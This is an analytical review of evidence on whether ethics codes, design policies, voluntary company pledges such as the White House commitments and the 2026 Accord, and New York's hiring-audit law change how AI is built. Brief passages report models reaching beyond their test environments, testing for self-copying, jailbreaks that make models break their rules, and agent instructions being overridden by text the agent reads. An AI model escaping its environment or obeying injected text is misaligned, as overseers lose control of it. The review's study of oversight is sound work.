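The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. The researchers tracked whether students opened the code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page that linked to it. Excluding the two students who did neither didn't change the result. The researchers didn't track the professionals, for privacy reasons, so some of them may have barely looked at the code.

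In the Volkswagen situation, 42 of the 105 professionals said they would write the software. The share was 43% among those who had seen the code and 38% among those who hadn't. Yet 100 of the 105 thought that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for an organisation's success.

After the last situation, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might decide better if they saw how their choices resembled famous scandals. That is plausible, but students who follow such news may already have been more cautious, and those who had just agreed to write the software had a reason not to mention the scandal. Only one professional mentioned it, so the researchers couldn't repeat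 the comparison among professionals. A better test would give a randomly chosen half of the participants a short account of the case beforehand.

The experiment is weaker evidence against codes than its main result suggests, because its groups were so small that it could reliably detect only large effects. On a question that divided people evenly, the code would have had to shift the professionals' answers by about 27 percentage points, or the students' by about 35, for an 80% chance of detection. The experiment would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed one developer's mind in ten.

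The biggest gap was in a situation about intellectual property, where 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first action, against 50% of those who hadn't. But the researchers made 22 comparisons, 11 for each group, and about one of those would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual threshold, which they corrected for. Students chose the first action at almost the same rate whether they had seen the code or not (45% and 47%).

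The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered, so the experiment compares a code with a general appeal to ethics. Both may have worked equally well, or neither may have worked. Some of the comparison group may already have learned the code, since 39 of the 105 professionals knew that the ACM had one. A single reading during a questionnaire is also a much weaker treatment than working for years at a company that trains people in its code and disciplines those who break it. Murphy-Hill, quoted in NC State's *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), still considered it admirable that the ACM maintained an up-to-date code.

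### Codes in other fields

Earlier experiments outside software gave mixed results. McNamara and colleagues list six studies of simulated decisions in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. One of those two was the study of business students whose design McNamara and colleagues adapted. This count gives little information about the size of the effects, and journals may be more willing to publish studies that find an effect.

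Researchers who pool such studies are somewhat more positive, especially about enforcement. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a dissertation that combines earlier results, concludes that codes, enforcement and support from top management each have a significant positive effect on decisions and behaviour. This partly conflicts with the meta-analysis Mittelstadt cites, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect. Both found evidence that enforcement works, although *Good apples in good barrels* notes that this evidence comes from a limited number of studies. In this research, the enforcer is usually the employer, not a public authority.

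Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, proposes that a code's effect depends on several things besides its existence, including its content and how often the company communicates about it. McNamara and colleagues tested only one code and communicated it only once.

Questionnaires also record what people intend to do rather than what they do. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), a meta-analysis of more than thirty years of research on unethical choices at work, found that several factors predicted behaviour better than they predicted intentions. One possible reason is that people sometimes misbehave on impulse, without the deliberation that a questionnaire encourages. If codes are also more closely related to behaviour than to intentions, a study of intentions could miss an effect on behaviour at work.

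### A reminder, a manual and better data

A larger experiment avoided this problem by measuring what developers built. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had roughly 400 machine learning engineers write software that predicted people's mathematical ability from the biographical details on a job application. About four-fifths were on a university training course, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers.

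The engineers applied their software to 20,000 people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so the researchers could compare each prediction with a real score. They also submitted pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender, to see whether the software treated them differently.

Cowgill and colleagues randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

- The first group trained its software on a flawed sample that did not properly represent the population. Employers often have this problem, because they hold performance records only for the people they hired.
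- The second received a sample without the flaw.
- The third received the flawed sample and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the flawed sample, the reminder, and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing random errors. It did less to stop the software from consistently underrating certain people. A company that sent its developers such a reminder could therefore truthfully report better accuracy while the people its software underrated saw little benefit.

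More surprisingly, the engineers who got the technical paper produced worse software as a group than those who got only the reminder. Those who understood the paper did reduce bias, but most didn't follow its advice, even though it was explained briefly in plain language and their performance on the task counted. This is evidence against the idea that developers fail to apply principles mainly because nobody has told them how. The successful minority may also have been better engineers in general, so making everyone follow the advice might not produce equally good results.

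Better data did the most to reduce bias. About a third of the improvement came from the engineers' behaviour. Those with good data worked longer hours and responded more strongly to performance incentives, which the researchers had also varied at random. An extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. If penalties work like these incentives, a fine for biased software will have less effect on developers whose data are too poor for them to fix the problem.

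This is a reason to regulate the data rather than tell developers to be careful, and to address the rules to the company, since an individual developer often has to use whatever data the company has. But the researchers gave developers a good dataset, whereas a company legally required to use representative data may find that nobody has collected any.

In the experiment, Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased software. Combining a man's predictions with a woman's, however, improved accuracy, because engineers of the same gender tended to make similar errors.

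### Explaining an eye test

Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most relevant to design rules, in which they gave developers a policy and checked whether they complied with it. The participants in *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* were 124 graduate students, most with some work experience in software or data science. They had to explain an imaginary device that screens people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A nurse or volunteer photographs the patient's eye with a smartphone and a special lens, and a model rates the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

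The students spent about eight hours each designing web pages that explained both the device and individual results. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of six policies to follow. Three of the policies were a single sentence asking for plain-language documentation and clear, timely and accessible explanations, adapted from the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The other three added a detailed list of requirements, including an eighth-grade reading level for users without training. Within each set of three, one policy gave its purpose as preserving people's dignity, one as helping people and AI work together, and one gave no purpose.

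The course graded students on whether they discussed their compliance, so they lost no marks for failing to comply. The researchers then judged the pages against nine of the requirements:

| Requirement | Which policy stated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system and the model's role | Both | 61% complied, more often with the long policy |
| Name whoever is responsible for the system | Both | Almost nobody complied |
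| Explain each result, at least well enough for an expert | Both | 68% complied |
| Make explanations clear and accessible to the intended users | Both | 2% complied |
| Show that the model is accurate | Long only | 82% complied, with no significant difference between policies |
| Disclose personal data used, limitations, remedies for them, and how to report harm | Long only | Few complied, but more did with the long policy |

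Abba Omar and colleagues had expected the detailed policy to produce better explanations. It led more students to mention the items it listed, though most still left them out. It had no detectable effect on clarity, which depends on the whole text rather than on any item a writer can add. The stated purpose also had almost no effect. The researchers couldn't tell from a student's pages which purpose the student had been given, unless the pages used the word "dignity".

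Students mostly wrote about what they already knew. Nearly all highlighted parts of the eye photograph with standard software tools, often without explaining what the highlighting meant. Although 81% said they were writing for medical staff and 48% for patients, 79% included Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that most patients would not recognise. One student printed the numerical scores for the photograph's top row of pixels. Only three wrote descriptions that a broad audience could understand, and one of those compared the software to a helpful friend who sorts pictures.

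Students could check the reading-level requirement with free websites that calculate such scores, but the researchers found no student who offered a score as evidence. Students relied on their own opinion instead. One considered the language "very plain and accessible" in pages that the researchers judged inaccessible to patients. Of the 31 students who claimed to have evidence that their explanations were clear, the researchers agreed with two.

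The researchers judged the pages themselves instead of asking patients to read them. They acknowledge that their expertise and their earlier interviews with doctors and makers of such devices may have made them harsher than ordinary users. Even so, the 2% figure would be badly wrong only if patients were remarkably well informed. Some students also compared their policies with one another, which may have hidden a real difference between the groups.

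### What enforcement could add

Nobody in this experiment faced a penalty for ignoring the policy, so the results show only the effect of its wording. Abba Omar and colleagues conclude that policy language by itself does little to move developers beyond what they already know and intend to do, and believe it needs to be backed by training or enforcement. Some students also suggested outside audits. The experiment tested none of these measures, so its results can only suggest which failures they might fix.

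Enforcement would probably work best on requirements that take only a sentence to meet. A student who expected to lose marks for not naming whoever was responsible could easily have added a line. Disclosing the personal data would have been almost as simple, because the device used only the patient's age, gender and eye photographs. But somebody other than the developer would have to check, because the researchers disagreed with 71% of students' claims to have named whoever was responsible.

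A penalty might do less to improve clarity, because many of these students apparently couldn't write for a patient, and some didn't realise it. Some published a table showing that the model was less reliable for certain groups, but didn't tell health workers to take extra care with those patients. One student called plain language "a delicate balance", because simplifying might lose critical information. Another objected that engineers should spend their time "working on actual systems" and that nobody usually expects perfect English from them.

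Marking these students on compliance might therefore have raised formal compliance without making their explanations much more useful. Sceptics expect the same result from the law, but the cause would be different here, because employers with empty harassment policies could have written better ones, while these students may not have been able to write better explanations.

Developers who lack the skill to do careful work can't choose to do it, however large the penalty, which is a limit of the deterrence argument. The immediate remedy is training. Abba Omar and colleagues recommend having students revise their drafts, write for one specific reader, and test the result on a real user. A company facing a large enough fine could also hire a medical writer or pay patients to try out the text, which a student with a homework deadline normally wouldn't do. A penalty could therefore improve a company's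 explanations even if its developers never learned to write for patients.

Researchers could test the effect of a penalty on students by grading a random half of one class on compliance. Both halves would need the same audience, because knowing exactly who will read an explanation might itself improve it. Patients could then answer questions about the explanations they had read.

A grade would still be an imperfect substitute for a fine. It arrives within weeks and affects the person who wrote the explanation. A fine usually affects the company, perhaps years later, and affects the developer only through how managers respond.

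### How managers respond to news of regulation

Managers decide how much time and help developers get, and a survey suggests that just reading about the law affects their plans. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than a thousand US managers for *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*. They randomly assigned some of them to read about one form of regulation: a proposed general law on AI, the work of the agency that oversees their industry, existing laws such as those on negligence and civil rights, or a data privacy law.

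All four texts led managers to attach more importance to the safety of AI, and none raised their concern about its effect on jobs. All four also reduced the number of business processes in which managers intended to use AI over the following year, which averaged 3.4 across the sample. *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a Brookings summary by the same researchers, suggests that managers respond more to safety because accidents are easier to measure than bias or a lack of transparency. This explanation would support checkable rules, but the researchers offered it after seeing the results and didn't vary how measurable each issue was.

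For three of the four texts, managers who read about regulation also allocated two or three percentage points more of a hypothetical AI budget to strategy, mostly by allocating less to training staff and buying AI products. They wanted to hire more managers, but not more technical workers. This could be the beginning of symbolic compliance, with more planning and less capacity to do the work, but it could equally be a sensible first step for a company that has just learned of a new law.

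Like the ACM experiment, the survey measured intentions, and it focused more on companies that use AI than on those that build it. Smaller companies, which have less money to spare, showed a sharper trade-off between ethical concern and plans to adopt AI. The researchers found no such trade-off in the car and transport industry.

### What practitioners report

Outside experiments, most of the evidence on guidelines comes from asking people who build AI whether they use them, and the answers are fairly consistent. Hladikova and colleagues summarise studies in which practitioners cared about ethics or thought guidelines useful for their organisations, but didn't take ethics into account in their own work. In one survey they cite, practitioners rated guidelines as having very little effect on behaviour. Other research found that engineers saw ethics as a set of barriers and that its complex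 language kept them from applying it.

Practitioners tend to name organisational changes when asked what would help. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* combined a literature review with a survey of practitioners. It ranked diverse teams, governance bodies, leaders who oversee ethics, and strict standards for data collection and privacy among the top motivators. The ranking reflects opinions, and nobody tested whether companies with these features built better systems.

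Developers may not know what has influenced them. A developer who has never read their company's principles may use a testing tool that a colleague built because of them, and sincerely tell an interviewer that the principles played no part in the work. Others may exaggerate their interest in ethics to please the researcher. Both problems are reasons to study what developers write when no researcher is asking.

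### Ethics in instructions for coding agents

Many developers now delegate part of their work to coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with varying degrees of supervision. Developers give these agents standing instructions in files stored alongside the code, often named AGENTS.md. These files record which principles developers turn into instructions.

Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, inspected 25 software projects and picked out six examples. One project told the agent to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI", which leaves it unclear what the agent should do differently. Another told the agent to test for bias by checking whether outcomes differed when the qualifications were the same and only the name changed. It supplied names to use, including John Smith, José García and Lakshmi Patel. Only the second project's instruction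 gives another person a way to check whether the software meets it.

In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) extended this to 40,079 files from 8,893 public projects on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They used two language models to find statements that matched any of the Australian government's eight voluntary principles for AI, and checked samples by hand. They found such statements in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects.

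| Principle | Share of files | Typical instruction to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Ask a person before going ahead |
| Transparency and explainability | 16.0% | Explain changes and admit failures |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords and keys out of the code |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Avoid irreversible actions and run the tests |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Make text translatable and usable by people with disabilities |
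| Contestability | 1.2% | Point out judgement calls so that a person can overrule them |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Offer options without steering the user |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Don't overload the volunteers who run the project |

Gao and colleagues looked for instructions whose content matched a principle, whatever the reason behind them, so their finding doesn't show that ethics guidelines influenced two-fifths of these files. Developers had good practical reasons to keep passwords out of their code long before governments published AI principles. The rarest principles in the table are also those that least obviously benefit the person writing the file.

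Of the 702 samples that Gao and colleagues read closely, 57% named developers, project maintainers or community members as the people who benefit from the instruction, while only 20% named the software's users or society. None of the 93 files they read on fairness mentioned discrimination or bias. This suggests that such instructions appear in no more than about 3% of the fairness files, so the list of names that Treude and colleagues found is probably unusual. Many of these projects may make no decisions about people, in which case a bias test would be pointless. But the result also fits the eye-test experiment, where students mostly supplied what they already knew how to produce. Deciding what counts as unfair treatment, unlike translating a menu, isn't a familiar programming task.

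Developers also rarely back their ethical instructions with technical restrictions. Most of the instructions are ordinary sentences, which an agent may ignore or other text it reads may override. A developer can instead write a "hook", a script that runs automatically at a set point and can block an action, or change the settings that determine what the agent may do. One project's settings blocked a command that had repeatedly destroyed people's work. Hooks, settings and similar technical files made up only 1.4% of the files with ethical content, although this may be an undercount, because code that blocks an action need not contain recognisably ethical language.

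Even the accountability instructions require fairly little of people. Of the 95 files on accountability that Gao and colleagues read, 57 required a person's approval before the agent acted, and 15 called for a person to review its output. Someone can approve an action without understanding it. A few developers used their instructions to reduce transparency. Of 15 files that dealt with crediting AI for its contributions, six included instructions to remove the credit.

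Nobody has yet tested whether agents obey these instructions. Treude and colleagues propose comparing agents that have the files with agents that don't. Researchers could run the same programming task thousands of times, randomly varying whether the agent gets a vague principle, a specific test or a hook that blocks the forbidden action, and then examine the software. With that many runs, they could detect small effects that the ACM experiment would have missed, though the results would apply to agents and not to the people who instruct them.

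## What companies did with their voluntary pledges

A public promise to a government is a strong form of voluntary guideline because the company signs in its own name, the text is short, and journalists are likely to ask about it later. If voluntary guidelines change what companies do, the effect should be visible here.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Biden White House's 2023 AI commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. They used 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the eight commitments.

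The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple last with 13%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | Companies that make no such content got full marks |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% | Two showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
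| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% | Two shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% | Two covered every risk the text lists |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | None showed that it helps citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | 2 | 34% | Eight scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% | Eleven scored zero |

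Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Wang and colleagues list Palantir in their summary among the eleven companies that scored zero, but give it all three points in their detailed scores. Using the detailed score would raise the average from 17% to 23%.

Companies did best on the pledges that took the least extra effort. They would describe their models' abilities anyway, because they want customers. Half of the signatories made no audio or image models, so they couldn't fail the commitment on marking such content. The other eight still averaged 84% on it, and six of them sat on the steering committee of an industry group that writes a technical standard for labelling content. This supports voluntary standards, at least when the companies that follow them also help to write them.

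### How one indicator was scored

The companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse and harm. Wang and colleagues gave a company this point if its documents identified such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Google and Inflection earned it because they had made the teams' assessments part of the process before a launch and had authorised the teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team set up four years earlier, but got no point because nothing it had published showed that the team had any power.

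Another scorer could reasonably have decided some of these cases differently. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76%). They awarded about half the points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The researchers were still refining their criteria while scoring, so scorers who started with the finished criteria might agree more often. But the pledges' wording, with phrases such as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", gave scorers little guidance.

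Wang and colleagues resolved most of this vagueness in the companies' favour. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two organisations that fight child abuse, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abusive material there.

### Silence and the missing comparison

A company also scored zero if the researchers found no relevant document. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep most of its promises in private and still score badly. It might have good reasons not to publish its security measures, since a detailed account of how it guards its model weights could help someone steal them.

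Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that companies which make public promises should give the public some evidence that they keep them. They also point out that each indicator on weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger. The rule also has the practical advantage that a company can raise its score simply by publishing what it does. But the 17% therefore measures how much companies disclosed about protecting their weights, and their actual security may be much better or no better.

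The wording of a promise can also make a score misleading. The companies promised either to set up rewards for people who report faults in their models or to add AI systems to their existing reward schemes. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators, so the five companies that did only one scored 50%, even though they had arguably kept their promise. Counting either scheme as enough would raise the average for this commitment from 34% to 50%.

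The scores can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, though both groups had more than fifteen months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the pledge didn't cause the gap.

A better test would score the signatories before and after they signed, and score similar companies that did not sign over the same period. Suppose the signatories' scores rose from 40% to 52% and the other companies' scores rose from 20% to 32%. Both groups would have gained 12 points, so the comparison would show no effect from the pledge. Even with this test, a higher score could mean that a company  had published more, without changing its conduct.

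### Reporting a fault

In February 2024 a researcher ran a more direct test by using the channels for reporting faults that companies had promised. Many of the signatories had also told the British government that they would maintain such channels. The researcher looked for each company's procedure, sent test reports, and marked the results out of 20. The reports covered both ordinary security holes and faults in the models themselves, such as ways to make a model ignore its safeguards.

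Google's main entry and Nvidia's got full marks, while Microsoft's and a separate entry for Google DeepMind got 18. No other entry reached 17, the score a company would have earned just by listing an email address and answering it. Six of the sixteen entries scored 6 or less, including Stability AI's, which scored 1. The researcher could find every company's press contact within minutes, so the companies evidently knew how to make themselves reachable when they wanted to be.

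These results are nearly three years old, and companies may have improved since. They are still useful as a check on the later study, because the two disagree about some companies:

| Company | Test reports, February 2024 | Rewards for reporting faults, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 20 out of 20 | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18 out of 20 | 100% |
| Anthropic | 13 out of 20 | 100% |
| OpenAI | 12 out of 20 | 100% |

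Nvidia had an exceptionally clear way to report a fault, but Wang and colleagues found no reward for doing so. The later study is closer to the wording of the pledge, because the White House text asked for rewards, while the test reports are closer to its purpose of having companies hear about faults and fix them. Neither study checked whether the companies fixed anything.

The reward schemes could leave out a lot. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told Transformer in 2024 that OpenAI's scheme excluded faults in its models. The schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out important problems such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Stein-Perlman thought the promise was so vague that even schemes with these gaps arguably met it. This suggests that companies will sometimes do the minimum for the sake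 of their reputation alone, when no law requires it, and that writing the same vague promise into law would not by itself make them do more.

Companies' red-teaming also fell short of their pledges. The White House text listed a model's ability to copy itself as one of the risks to test for. According to Transformer, Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it, although Meta said it tested for related hacking abilities. OpenAI tested GPT-4o before releasing it in 2024 but squeezed the work into a week, and a whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. On a yes-or-no indicator for internal red-teaming, a company gets the same point for a week of testing as for six months.

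### Disclosure that no law required

The White House study covers one point in time, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which two of the same researchers helped to create, allows a comparison over time. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products build on. Wang and colleagues describe the index's 100 indicators as covering what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model's own properties, and its use in society. For most of the index's history, no law required companies to publish most of this information.

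In the first edition, in October 2023, ten companies scored 37 out of 100 on average. In the second, in May 2024, fourteen companies averaged 58. Much of the increase came from a change in method. The researchers searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but asked companies to submit reports for the second. Each company disclosed previously unpublished information relevant to 16.6 indicators on average. Without those new disclosures, the second edition's average would have been about 41, only slightly above the first's.

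This is still quite a large effect. Companies published information they had kept private because academics asked for it and planned to print each company's answers next to its competitors', even though nobody could fine them for refusing. The request was also much more specific than a typical ethics guideline, since each indicator covered a particular fact.

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell to 40 out of 100 in its third edition, published in December 2025. Among the thirteen companies scored, IBM received 95, while xAI and Midjourney received 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies, including xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. But companies were also publishing less about their training data and computing power as competition grew. IBM's score shows that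 a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers if it wants to. IBM may do so because its business customers ask for this information.

The index shows that voluntary disclosure can rise quickly under public pressure and fall again within two years. More disclosure doesn't necessarily mean a safer product, because a company could score well by fully describing a dangerous model.

### When a pledge became costly

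Most of the promises so far cost little to keep, but one that Anthropic made in September 2023 could have been very expensive. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company said it would pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. Anthropic made this promise alone, and it applied regardless of what competitors did.

Anthropic's policy seems to have affected at least one product. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and with filters against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It said it could not rule out that the model had reached a level at which the policy required these measures. Anthropic might have added some of them anyway, but the policy had specified them in advance, and the company applied them to its most important model.

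In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. The company argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It also said that the science of testing models was less clear-cut than it had hoped, that governments had done less than it had expected, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements without government help.

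In place of the old promise, Anthropic said it would publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals. It also said it would delay development if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Critics replied that a promise to stop matters only when a company has a lot to lose by stopping. Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023, so the promise was meant to hold under competition. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, found the change understandable but took it as more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never reach a point where someone had to raise the alarm.

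Supporters of binding rules would have predicted this outcome, since they expect a company that takes precautions alone to lose out to its competitors. Anthropic gave safety, not profit, as its reason, but both favour the same decision, so outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

A company that sincerely believes the safety argument could easily promise to pause if its main competitors did too. But each company would need to know that the others had stopped, and would have to resist carrying on while they were paused. A conditional pledge therefore needs much of what supporters of law ask for, including outside inspection and some penalty for cheating.

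The new reports are at least easier to check than the old promise, because anyone can see whether a report has appeared. To check the promise, an outsider would have had to know what Anthropic's unreleased models could do and whether its safeguards were adequate, and Anthropic was the main judge of both. Some laws now also require frontier AI companies to follow the safety policies they publish.

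### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain.) The two-page text followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

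1. Each company has internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

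The Accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The original text had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on five, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists. Outsiders could check some of these promises far more easily than others:

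| Promise | Deadline | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company announces one, but not what power it has |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company names one |
| Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Whether the roadmap appears, and what it contains |
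| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | 31 January 2027 | Little, and a company that merely "aims" to meet can't clearly break its word |

By 6 December none of these deadlines had arrived, so the companies had delivered their signatures, a meeting and a timetable.

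The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by setting dates and requiring outside auditors to examine the controls. Wang and colleagues complained that the earlier text didn't define what would count as keeping a promise or set up any way to monitor progress. But the auditors report to the company's board, not to the public, and Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise in full by hiring an auditor on 30 December, yet not receive the first report until 2028.

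Much will depend on what the auditors examine. The Accord asks them to assess whether a company's controls are working. An auditor could rely on the company's own account, much as Google's privacy assessor did. An auditor who tried to make a model break out of its test environment would learn much more, but would need the company's permission and extensive access. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the auditor will "monitor model safety", which could cover either approach.

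### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the Accord, on 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and leaves the text open to others. A list dated the next day in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the Accord.

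The companies' promises vary a lot in strength. The companies commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to building mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is fairly specific, but outsiders can't test it without access to the company's systems.

The promise of outside testing is much weaker. Companies promised to support evaluation by independent experts only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep this promise without letting in any outside testers, by saying that testing wasn't appropriate. A company that already lets some in wouldn't have to do anything new.

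The easiest promise to check is the signatories' joint agreement to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. If they do this, researchers could compare companies without interpreting hundreds of differently organised documents, which Wang and colleagues had to do. Each signatory would still decide which of its findings were too sensitive to publish, so the repository might omit unfavourable results.

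Governments also promised confidential channels through which employees can report serious risks without fear of retaliation. These channels could do more for outside checking than the companies' own promises, because employees may know about tests that a company has suppressed.

The French group CeSIA said that the declaration has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. Unlike the Accord, it also sets no deadlines, so a Paris signatory that has done nothing by 2028 could say that it is still working on its commitments.

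## New York City's bias audit law for hiring software

None of these pledges carries a fine. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use for hiring and promotion, does. The city passed it in 2021 and began to enforce it on 5 July 2023, becoming the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. An employer that uses a covered tool has three duties, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026):

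- An independent auditor must test the tool every year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity.
- The employer must post a summary of the latest results on its website.
- It must tell applicants in the city that it will use the tool, and what the tool assesses.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024) that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. They put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, the top fine for one violation every day.

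The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties. The law applies to an employer that gives the software's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, but not to one that reverses the weights and never lets the score overrule the interviewer.

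### The impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 200 men and 150 women apply for a job and the software selects 60 men and 30 women, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination that deserves a closer look. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a court can find discrimination when the ratio is above 0.8 or no discrimination when it is below.

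Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the impact ratio of 0.67 but not to improve it. The employer can keep using the software, subject to other discrimination laws. Lawmakers expected publicity to lead applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to look for better ones.

Many tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a gap among the top scorers. For example, if 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

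Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a 2026 paper, objects that the city's worked example seems to merge all the data, which obscures differences between jobs and even between employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The software picks 40 men and 20 women for the first, and 20 men and 40 women for the second. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.5 for each job, but it is 1.0 in the merged data because 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women are selected.

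### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and the researchers checked what they found. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The rates were only slightly higher among the 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

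These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use hiring software, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that its tool wasn't covered, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit had to publish one. The researchers therefore couldn't count how many employers broke the law. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

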